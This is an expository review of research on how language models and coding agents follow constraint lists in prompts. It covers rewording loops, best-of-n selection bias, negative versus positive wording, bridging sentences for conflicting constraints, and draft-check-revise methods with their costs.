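Rewording a constraint is most clearly justified when the agent misunderstood it, but misunderstandings make up only about an eighth of the failures. Splitting a constraint into separate items may help with some partial compliance. An agent that has to "report changed files, commands run, and test results" can forget one of the three more easily than if each is a separate item. But an agent that renames a function in nine files out of ten has understood the constraint, so rewording it probably wouldn't help.

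Clearer wording doesn't help much with deprioritised constraints either. An agent that has a limit of 50 changed lines but believes the fix needs 80 already understands the limit. The user has to decide whether the limit or the fix matters more, and state that in the prompt.

The largest category, "not perceived", is also the least certain. It means that the agent showed no sign of trying to meet the constraint, but an agent that noticed the constraint and ignored it would look the same. The model that assigned the labels was given only the constraint and the judge's explanation of the failure, not the agent's work, and had to pick the most likely category even when the evidence was unclear. Some of the failures may not be real, since the judge agreed with experienced engineers on only 89.4% of a sample of checks. Zhu and colleagues describe the labels as inferences made afterwards, not measured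 causes.

Some of these failures may also be due to the scaffold rather than the wording. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 58.5% of the checks in one scaffold and 30.8% in the other, with the same task instructions. When a model repeatedly fails a constraint, it therefore makes sense to check that the constraint reaches the model before rewording it.

Testing the failed constraint without the others can narrow down the cause further. If the model follows it, the wording is probably clear enough, and the problem is more likely to be the length of the list or a conflict with another constraint. If the model still fails, the wording may be unclear, or the model may not be able to follow the constraint.

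### A loop that rewrites failing constraints

Purpura and colleagues skip the diagnosis and let a model try different wordings. Their workflow starts from the lists of "Ensure" constraints that they added to prompts from InfoBench:

1. Mixtral 8x7B or Llama 3.1 8B writes three responses to the prompt.
2. The judge model scores each response on each constraint.
3. The workflow turns the scores into sentences that state whether each has gone up or down since the last round.
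4. A planner, Llama 3.3 70B, reads these sentences along with the earlier responses and edits. It proposes three ways to change the list. Each way is to rephrase a constraint, split it, merge it with others or change the order.
5. The same large model carries out the edits, which gives three new versions of the list.
6. The cycle repeats until the responses get a perfect score, two rounds bring no improvement, or five rounds have passed.
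7. The workflow returns the list with the highest score, or the original if no version beat it.

| | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a perfect score from the start | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Prompts that improved | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Prompts that did not improve | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Average gain, all prompts | 0.0536 | 0.0456 |
| Average gain, Easy Set | 0.0257 | 0.0255 |
| Average gain, Hard Set | 0.0823 | 0.0677 |

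Scores run from 0 to 1, so the average gains are 5.4 and 4.6 points, on top of the nine points from adding the list. The average gains are about three times as large on the Hard Set, where far fewer prompts started with a perfect score.

Rephrasing was the most common edit, at 0.88 per prompt, followed by splitting (0.14) and reordering (0.12). The planner never merged constraints. Prompts that improved averaged 0.35 splits and those that didn't averaged 0.10, but reordering was slightly more common in prompts that didn't improve. Splitting may help, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the planner chose the edits. Its instructions recommended splitting for long constraints with several parts and reordering when nothing else seemed likely to work.

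The workflow in Purpura and colleagues' paper stops after two rounds without improvement, so a prompt that never improves gets exactly two. Improved prompts averaged 2.38 rounds and the others 2.00, but because the stopping rule sets the second figure, the difference is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that success takes persistence.

In the most relevant test, the planner was given the responses without the scores. The share of prompts that improved fell from 41.1% to 38.1% for Mixtral and from 35.2% to 34.4% for Llama, a difference of about 15 prompts and four prompts out of 500. Differences this small could be due to chance, although Purpura and colleagues call the scores "crucial". A problem such as a review having only two sentences can presumably be detected from the response alone. But the workflow still used the scores to choose the final version, so this test doesn't show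 that they are unnecessary.

### When the rewrite changes the request

For the hotel reviews, the workflow split three constraints that each contained two conditions:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 reviews from 10 different customers | Exactly 10 reviews; reviews from 10 different customers |
| A summary after the 10 reviews | A summary; the summary comes after the reviews |
| A summary with the overall sentiment and key points | The overall sentiment; the key points |

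The list grew from eight constraints to 11 without changing what the user wanted, and the score rose by 0.125. The score would rise by the same amount if one of the eight original constraints went from failed in all three responses to met in all three.

Other rewrites add details. A training challenge that had to be "simple enough for everyone" became one with a manageable duration, an accessible type of activity and minimal requirements. These details are a reasonable guess at what the user meant, and the score rose by 0.05. "Interesting" names for a YouTube channel became "creative, unique, and memorable" names, and the score rose by 0.03. With three constraints and three responses, the judge could award at most 90 points, so a gain of 0.03 is less than three points and could easily be noise.

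Another prompt shows how a rewrite can go wrong. The user asked for a paragraph comparing learning a language to a long journey, which had to "use odd-numbered sentences" and have its longest sentence at the exact midpoint. The user almost certainly meant an odd number of sentences, because with an even number no sentence is in the middle. The workflow instead produced a constraint allowing only sentences numbered with odd integers, starting from 1.

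A response with four sentences labelled 1, 3, 5 and 7 fits the new wording, and a judge asked about odd-numbered sentences could well accept it. But four is an even number, so the response has no middle sentence. A good paragraph of seven unlabelled sentences would break the new constraint. The score still rose by 0.3667, one of the largest gains among the printed examples.

The list for this prompt has six constraints, so each can add at most 0.167 to the score. The workflow reworded two of them, the one about odd numbers and the one about the longest sentence, which together could add at most 0.333. The gain was larger than that, so some of it must have come from constraints whose wording hadn't changed. The new wording may have helped the model with the whole task, or the later responses may have scored higher by chance.

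The planner's instructions say that an edit must not change the meaning, but no step checks this. The printed prompts for the planner and the editor include the list of constraints but not the user's original request. It's sensible to compare each rewrite with the original by looking for a response that would satisfy one and break the other. Here, the seven unlabelled sentences would have exposed the problem.

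### The best score is partly luck

Even when rewording keeps the meaning the same, the reported gains are too high because the workflow scores several versions of a list and keeps the best. Some versions score well because the model happened to write good responses that time.

Suppose that rewording has no effect at all, so that *n* versions of a list are equally good. Each measured score is then the true quality *μ* plus random error with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best score will on average be

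$$\mathbb{E}[\max(s_1, \dots, s_n)] = \mu + c_n\sigma$$

where *cₙ* is 0.85 for three versions, 1.16 for five and 1.35 for seven. A prompt that doesn't improve goes through two rounds with three new versions each, which makes seven versions with the original. Random error of about 0.07 to 0.08 per score would be enough to produce the whole average gain among prompts that didn't start with a perfect score. With six constraints and three responses, a single constraint going from completely failed to completely met in one response moves the score by 0.056, so errors of that size are not far-fetched.

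Luck would also make a prompt more likely to "improve" as the planner tries more edits. With seven equally good versions and no ties, the original has the best score only one time in seven, so 86% of the prompts would appear to improve. Purpura and colleagues ran the workflow with one, two and three edits per round. The table compares their results with what luck alone would produce, again leaving out prompts with a perfect score from the start (and assuming that their share was the same in each run):

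| Edits per round | Luck alone | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| 2 | 80% | 69% | 66% |
| 3 | 86% | 80% | 73% |

The real figures are lower than expected by chance, probably because many versions scored the same as the original. So the number of improved prompts is no evidence that rewording works. The size of some gains is better evidence. The score on one prompt, for inventing the rules of a board game and making a move, rose by 0.48 after the workflow specified what the updated board should show, which is hard to attribute to luck alone.

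The remedy is to score the chosen version again after the search ends. The model writes new responses to both the original list and the chosen one, and the judge compares them. If the prompt will be reused with different inputs, the new test should also use inputs that were not part of the search. Purpura and colleagues report no such test, and because their workflow returns the original whenever nothing beats it, its results can never show a loss.

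Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, did use a separate test set, and some of their results got worse. The GEPA program improves prompts using written feedback, such as an explanation of which condition a response failed. A model reads the feedback on a few responses and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few requests, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set. It then picks a prompt from the pool to rewrite next, favouring those that score best on at least some of the requests. Finally, it returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

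One of the benchmarks was IFBench, which uses constraints that a program can check. These are the scores on the test set:

| Prompt | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.90 | 47.79 |
| GEPA | 38.61 | 52.72 |
| GEPA, also combining parts of different prompts | 28.23 | 55.95 |
| Always rewriting the best prompt so far | 30.44 | not tested |

The original prompt was in the pool from the start, so any prompt that replaced it must have scored at least as well on the validation set. Yet for Qwen3 8B, two of the methods returned prompts that scored 6.5 and 8.7 points lower than the original on new requests. If Agrawal and colleagues had reported only validation scores, both methods would have appeared to match or beat the original prompt.

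GEPA gained only 1.7 points on IFBench with Qwen3 8B and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 20 and 31 points on a benchmark of questions that require several documents. This makes sense because every request in IFBench has its own constraints, so GEPA can learn general advice about following constraints but not the best wording for any one of them. Some of that advice carries over between models, since the prompt GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 2.0 points.

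In a later experiment reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA used written feedback to revise a prompt, which raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals. The original prompt had apparently left out what the scoring program required, so the feedback revealed missing requirements rather than better wording for existing ones. The result comes from a single run of GEPA, and another run might have produced a better or worse prompt.

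### Positive wording and prohibitions

Common advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what to avoid. This advice dates from older models, and *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) found that models of the GPT-3 generation often carried out a task as usual when the prompt told them not to. Recent experiments partly support the advice, but results differ as much between models as between wordings.

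Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the end of the standing instructions for 86 programming tasks. Agents had to put the comment "# @tracked" at the start of every Python function they added or changed. No agent would do this unprompted, so compliance is good evidence that the agent followed the rule. The researchers wrote the rule in four ways and ran each task three times. The table gives the share of runs in which every function had the comment:

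| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify… without…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

The prohibition lowered Sonnet's compliance by 54 percentage points compared with the direct wording. For Opus the difference was seven points, which could be due to chance. Explaining that an audit system uses the marker made no difference to Opus, tripled gpt-oss-120b's compliance and lowered Sonnet's by 22 points. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied less than 1.5% of the time with every wording.

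Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional rules because they first have to judge whether the condition applies. But the direct wording also covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies, so it requires the same judgment. Word order may matter more, since the direct version opens with the action. The experiment tested only one sentence per style and one unusual rule, so it can't show which explanation is right. But it shows that a wording that works for one model may fail with another, even one from the same company.

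Zhan, Hu and colleagues (*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, 2026) tested more sentences on an equally simple constraint, an exact word count. They used 100 short requests, and a program counted the words in each answer. The first six rows of the table are averages over 11 models. The last two rows come from a separate test of nine models, in which the plain wording scored 54.9%.

| Wording | Compliance | Difference from the plain wording |
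|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | – |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% | −6.7 |
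| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% | −18.2 |

Negation alone can't explain these results. The double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain wording. The last sentence in the table contains no negation and did almost as badly as the worst of the "avoid" wordings. Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, the position of the number and sentence structure all play a part.

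The results also fit a simpler pattern, in which every wording that contains the phrase "exactly N words" stayed within seven points of the plain one, and every wording without it lost at least 8.6 points. This holds for four additional "avoid" and "no… except" wordings that the researchers tried. The phrase is probably very common in training data. The pattern was identified only after the results were known, so it would need its own test, but it suggests using the most conventional wording for a constraint.

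Zhan and colleagues also found that people agreed about what the sentences meant even where the models' compliance differed greatly. When eight to 12 words was acceptable, the "do not" wording had no clear effect.

Both experiments reword a positive demand as a negative sentence. But some constraints are prohibitions to begin with, such as "no hashtags". These have no natural positive version and are often easy to follow. In *ANCHOR*, agents did best on constraints about dependencies, security and which files they could change, with average compliance between 67% and 72%. Zhu and colleagues point out that many of these are prohibitions or limits, which a cautious agent can satisfy by doing less. Compliance was lowest, at 41%, for constraints on what the agent had to report.

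Prohibitions are harder to follow when they forbid something the model would normally do. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied this in a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with requests such as naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris". In 27% of the failures, the instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word, which fits the popular explanation that mentioning a word makes the model more likely to use it. In most of the others, the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough.

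Tang suggests replacing a prohibition like this with steps for the alternative. For example, a rule against one way of styling a web page would become instructions for using another. That seems sensible when an alternative exists, but Tang didn't test it.

When a model understands a constraint but treats it as less important, it helps to state how binding the constraint is. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested constraints in a system prompt, the part of a prompt that a developer writes, against users who asked for the opposite. Average compliance rose from 78.3% with a simple constraint to 93.2% when the wording also ruled out attempts to override it. The average fell to 85.0% with an even stricter version, mostly because the effect varied so much between models. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, while a large Qwen3 model rose from 70.6% to 82.0%.

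Weak verbs can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Grok and DeepSeek models nearly always followed a rule that used the word "expects", but compliance fell sharply when the rule used "recommends". This behavior is reasonable because a recommendation is optional, so users should write "must" when a constraint is required.

### Reconciling two constraints

When two constraints conflict, rewording either one may not help, because the model still needs a way to satisfy both. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* therefore adds a third sentence, called a bridge, to the prompt. For a user who wants a full itinerary but has limited time, the bridge might be "combine related nearby attractions into single activities". The method needs no training, so any gain comes from the prompt.

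To find the conflicts, the model first writes 11 drafts, and a scoring program or a judge model decides how well each draft meets each constraint. The method then calculates how much the average score for constraint *j* drops in the drafts that satisfy constraint *i*:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\text{average score for } j - \text{average score for } j \text{ when } i \text{ is met}}{\text{average score for } j}$$

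Suppose 55% of all drafts are detailed enough, but only 20% of those under the word limit are. That is a relative drop of 0.64, and anything above 0.3 counts as a conflict. An algorithm then picks the set of links between constraints with the lowest total weight, and a model writes bridging text for the conflicts that remain. It also writes bridging text for constraints that have little effect on each other, so that the model given the prompt doesn't overlook one of them.

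Eleven drafts is a small sample. If five of them stay under the word limit, one draft changes the 20% figure by 20 points. The formula can also miss the worst conflicts. If every draft stays under the limit and is worse as a result, the two averages are identical and the formula gives zero.

The table shows constraint-level compliance for GPT-4o on three benchmarks:

| Prompt | IFEval | ComplexBench | FollowBench |
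|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 66.7% | 73.2% |
| Full method without bridges | 84.5% | 73.2% | 78.9% |
| Full method | 88.7% | 78.6% | 83.8% |
| Full method, with bridges written by hand | 87.0% | 76.8% | 82.0% |

The bridges account for four or five points, less than half of the total gain. Bridges written by hand did nearly as well, so someone who spots a conflict can write a bridge without doing the calculations. The full method helped most with conflicting constraints, where compliance rose from 63.5% to 85.6%.

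These figures need some caution. The paper reports a task completion rate, defined as the average score of the worst-met constraint in each response. On IFEval every constraint either passes or fails, so this rate can't be higher than the average over all constraints. Yet it is higher for every method. For GPT-4o with the original prompt, for example, the rate is 80.3% and the average is 78.9%. The paper also puts the extra computation at 24.5%, which is hard to reconcile with writing 11 drafts first.

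Like a rewrite, a bridge can change the request. For a text that should be both comprehensive and under 200 words, the paper suggests sections with bullet points. This would probably work, but a user who wanted a paragraph would be unhappy with it.

### When a constraint is missing

People who are dissatisfied with a response can reword their prompt or add something they left out. Alfageeh, Kazemi Zarkouei and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompts to Propositions*, studied this choice in 203 beginners who had to solve three small Python problems only by writing prompts. GPT-4 broke each of the 1,872 prompts into its constraints, and did so correctly for 225 of the 234 that were checked. The researchers could then tell whether a student had added a constraint, changed one, reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, or sent it again unchanged.

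Students who mostly added constraints tended to need fewer prompts (a correlation of −0.34). Changing, rewording and resending all went with slightly longer sessions (correlations between 0.16 and 0.18). Adding what is missing may well lead to a solution faster, but these correlations are weak. The cause could also run in the other direction, because a student who has been stuck for 15 prompts has probably run out of things to add.

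The data don't support another claim in the paper's abstract, that failing students often change their prompts more drastically. The average change between prompts was slightly larger in successful sessions (0.83 constraints) than in unsuccessful ones (0.71), and the difference was well within chance.

Failures are easy to misread, as one unsuccessful session shows. The student had to get a function called "counter" that counts the zeros in a list. In the third prompt, which was almost right, the student asked for a function that "uses the counter function" instead of one named "counter". The student didn't notice the mistake, wrote "it is stupid" three prompts later, and then began to specify loops and variables that had nothing to do with the problem. A message saying that the function had the wrong name would probably have been enough.

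After solving a problem, students could try to make their prompt shorter. In 35 of 41 cases, the shorter prompt that still worked had exactly the same constraints as the longer one. On simple tasks like these, many wordings evidently work as long as the prompt contains the right constraints. This doesn't show that wording never matters, because Alfageeh and colleagues compared only prompts that succeeded.

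## Is the list more useful as a check on the draft?

A constraint list can improve compliance more when used to check a finished draft than when included in the prompt, provided the check is accurate. When Mistral 7B listed the constraints itself and checked its own drafts, it did no better than with a one-sentence reminder. With a correct list and an exact check, it satisfied every constraint on 80.4% of IFEval prompts, up from 60.1%.

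### Drafting, checking and rewriting

These results come from DeCRIM ("decompose, critique and refine"), the method that Ferraz and colleagues developed alongside RealInstruct. It works like this:

1. The model writes a first draft from the user's original request.
2. A model lists the constraints in the request.
3. A critic, which is another model or the same one, checks the draft against the list. If the draft meets every constraint, it goes to the user. If not, the critic names the constraints that failed.
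4. The model gets the request, its draft and the criticism, and rewrites the draft. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to ten times.

For the holiday post, the model would write the first draft without using the list. The critic would then flag the draft for breaking the "no hashtags" constraint, and the model would write another without "#NoTagNeeded".

The researchers varied where the list came from and what checked the draft. In the table, the "correct list" is the set of constraints supplied with each benchmark. The "trained Mistral" is a copy of Mistral that they trained to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. The "scorer" is the checker that also decided the final result, which was GPT-4-Turbo on RealInstruct and a program on IFEval. The figures are the share of responses that satisfied every constraint.

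| List | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| None, general reminder in the prompt | None | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| None | Mistral | 77.2% | 59.5% |
| Mistral's own | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Trained Mistral | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct list | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Correct list | Trained Mistral | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Correct list | GPT-4 | not tested | 68.2% |
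| Correct list | Scorer | 93.7% | 80.4% |

Mistral was a poor critic, with an F1 score of 21.9% for finding violations, and training raised that only to 39.5%. Even so, replacing the untrained critic with the trained one raised the RealInstruct score by 5.3 points when Mistral wrote the list and by 3.9 when the list was correct. Replacing Mistral's list with a correct one raised the score by 3.3 points with the untrained critic and by 1.9 with the trained one.

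On IFEval, by contrast, the correct list helped more than the training did. The critic was trained on GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of real users' requests, which seldom contain the kind of constraint IFEval tests. It may also have learned some of GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes, which would help on RealInstruct, where GPT-4-Turbo did the scoring, but not on IFEval.

The largest gains came from replacing the trained critic with the scorer, which added 11.3 points on RealInstruct and 15.5 on IFEval. Ferraz and colleagues treat these results as an unrealistic upper limit. That is fair for RealInstruct, where Mistral could keep rewriting until it passed the same judge that scored it. It seems too cautious for IFEval, because users can also run a program to check a constraint such as "no commas".

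The smaller gains are less certain. On RealInstruct, the 3.7-point gain over the reminder amounts to 11 of 302 requests, and the researchers reported each version's best result from up to ten rounds.

### Why a weak check can do harm

A critic makes two kinds of error. It can pass a bad draft, which leaves things as they were, or it can reject a good one, which the rewrite may then spoil. Suppose a share *c* of first drafts meets every constraint. The critic rejects a share *d* of the bad drafts and *f* of the good ones, and a rewrite repairs a bad draft with probability *r* and spoils a good one with probability *b*. After one round, compliance changes by

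$$(1-c)\,d\,r - c\,f\,b$$

The better a model's first drafts are, the more accurate its critic has to be to improve compliance. Suppose a hypothetical critic rejects 30% of bad drafts and 20% of good ones, and rewriting fixes 40% of the rejected bad drafts but spoils 15% of the rejected good ones. If 76.8% of first drafts are good, as with Mistral and the reminder, compliance rises by half a percentage point. If 95% are good, it falls by 2.3 points. With a critic that rejects 80% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones, compliance would rise by 6.8 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

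Rewriting can also make a compliant answer worse in other ways. Ferraz and colleagues had another model compare the original answers with revisions made using the trained critic and Mistral's own list. The revisions won 37.1% of comparisons and lost 22.0% on RealInstruct, but won 17.1% and lost 29.5% on IFEval. IFEval's constraints are odder, and an answer rewritten to meet them can easily read worse.

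### A list makes the checker better

One way to improve the check is to use code for the constraints that code can test. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model split each request into constraints. The model wrote a short program to check constraints such as word counts and required keywords, and a question for a judge model to check tone and topic. A logic solver then combined the results, because a request can join constraints with "or" or "if".

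The test used 820 responses, of which 429 violated the request. A plain GPT-4.1 judge wrongly passed 347 of the 429. With the request split into constraints but no generated programs, GPT-4.1 wrongly passed 81, and adding the programs reduced that to 23. Most of the improvement therefore came without the programs, although the solver may account for some of it. All 23 remaining errors occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the checking program. Ordinary software could prevent this by passing the text to the program directly.

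The benchmark suits this method because a program can check eight of its ten types of constraint. The method also needs a capable model. GPT-4o mini did worse with it than as a plain judge, partly because it tried to check topics with code that only searched for a keyword.

### What models do with an exact report

Even a perfect check is useful only if the model can act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this with 19 models, which had up to eight chances to revise each text. After every draft, a program reported everything that was still wrong. In the hardest of three sets of tasks, the text had to have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and include several given words or phrases. The report stated how many words to add or remove and which phrases were missing. The table shows the share of 480 tasks (479 for the first three models)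 that each model had completed:

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 13.4% | 69.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

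The prompt already stated the required word count, so listing it again would probably not have improved the first draft much. The models lacked an accurate count of their own words. A model that counts its words in its reasoning before it answers would probably need fewer revisions.

Checking added much less where first drafts were already good. On tasks that specified the number of sentences and also banned certain words or restricted sentence length, 96.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts succeeded, and all of them did after two revisions.

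Llama 3.1 8B succeeded far more often than Qwen3 14B even when both revised the same drafts, so the quality of their first drafts doesn't explain the gap. A larger Qwen3 model typically left its word count unchanged when the report showed that it needed anything from ten words fewer to 20 words more. In 84.8% of the failed exact-length attempts, the model at some point returned a draft identical to an earlier one.

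Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts and reports once a model had begun to repeat itself. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft much more often, but its final success rate rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. Extra rounds also helped little, with 12 successes among 125 selected failures that could continue to round 32. A repeated draft is therefore a good reason to stop and try another model, or to cut the text by hand.

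Feedback may also partly replace reasoning. In *Ask, Fail, Repeat*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told models which requirements they had missed and let them answer up to three times. Reasoning models' lead shrank with each turn, and some models without reasoning had overtaken them by the third.

### The list or the verdict?

A critic gives the model a list of what matters and a verdict on each item. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of these separately on 1,000 difficult problems in subjects such as law and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten items. After the model's first answer, they asked it to improve the answer with no further help, with the whole checklist, or with only the items it had failed. The table shows the share of answers that met every item.

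| Model and help given | First answer | After 1 revision | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no help | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no help | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, failed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

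In the first revision, the checklist alone accounted for nearly all the improvement, and Llama did slightly better with the checklist alone than with the verdicts. The verdicts became important later, when most items were already right and the model had to find the few that weren't.

However, the jump from 29.5% to 70.7% is weak evidence about ordinary constraint lists. The researchers derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so the items contained information about the right answer that was missing from the problem. They also never put the checklist in the first prompt, where it might have worked just as well.

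When the critic does give a verdict, it should name the constraint. Su and colleagues took nine requests that GPT-4.1 had failed. When the feedback identified the violated constraint, GPT-4.1 fixed all nine in fewer than five rounds. When the feedback indicated only that the answer was unsatisfactory, three answers were still wrong after 15 rounds. The sample is tiny, but the result is hardly surprising.

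### Before the draft or after it

Elder and colleagues found that checking a draft can improve compliance even when the prompt already lists the constraints. They gave models a question followed by two to ten guidelines, then had them revise their answers in a step called Instruction Boosting. The share of guidelines followed rose by up to seven percentage points with two guidelines and up to four with ten. For Llama 3.3 70B with ten guidelines, it rose from 66% to 70%.

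In the most successful method, the model received its draft and the guidelines and wrote five revisions, and a judge model picked one. It helped less to have the judge name the violations and the model then rewrite the draft once, and explaining each violation brought no further improvement. The judge's verdicts were only 73% accurate, so some of the named violations were presumably false. A perfect judge choosing among the five revisions would have raised compliance to 75%. Five revisions also worked better than five new answers, which suggests that a flawed draft is a useful starting point. In up to 7 of 538 cases, though, the revised answer no longer addressed the question.

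*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* comes closest to comparing the two uses on the same prompts. Besides its own bridging sentences, the paper tests a reimplementation of DeCRIM with up to six rounds. It also has a version called "only explicit constraints". The name suggests a prompt with the extracted constraints and no bridging sentences, which would be close to a plain list. These are GPT-4o's constraint-level scores:

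| Method | IFEval | ComplexBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 78.9% | 66.7% | 73.2% |
| Only explicit constraints | 80.5% | 69.0% | 75.1% |
| DeCRIM | 86.2% | 75.1% | 81.0% |

If that reading is right, the list added about two points and the check added about eight. The paper emphasises that bridging beat DeCRIM by about three points, with an average of 1.2 turns instead of four. But bridging also depends on checking, because it begins with 11 scored drafts, which the turn counts appear to leave out. The paper's other figures contain inconsistencies, which is another reason not to rely on differences of two or three points.

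A cleaner test would compare four conditions: no list, a list in the prompt, the same list in a check on the draft, and the same list in both places. It would also need a condition in which the model revises its draft without the list, because revising might help by itself.

A model can do some of the checking before it answers. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trained a model to draft, review and revise within its reasoning. On prompts with several constraints, accuracy rose from 81% to 85% on the constraint types it was trained on, with a margin of error of five points. Results on other types were mixed.

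### What each use costs

Listing the eight constraints for the hotel reviews in the prompt adds about 150 tokens to every request. If a judge model checks a 300-token answer against each constraint separately, it has to process the request and the answer eight times. That takes around 3,000 tokens, or 20 times as many, not counting any reasoning or rewriting.

Checking all the constraints in one call is cheaper but less accurate than checking each in a separate call. At 2024 prices, Ferraz and colleagues paid $4.10 to have GPT-4-Turbo check 294 responses with one call per response, and its F1 score on violations was 48.5%. Separate calls with written reasoning cost $8.30, about three cents per response, and scored 65.5%.

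Using a bad critic can take more time than using a good one. On RealInstruct, Mistral took 2.5 hours to generate its answers with the reminder alone, 6.9 hours with the trained critic and 11.2 hours as its own critic. It probably spent much of the extra time rewriting drafts that needed no correction.

Most of this expense disappears for constraints that a program can check. Counting words takes almost no computation, and only the drafts that fail need another call to the model. If a model keeps to a word limit 90% of the time and usually fixes a failed draft on the first retry, enforcing the limit takes a little over one extra call for every ten requests.
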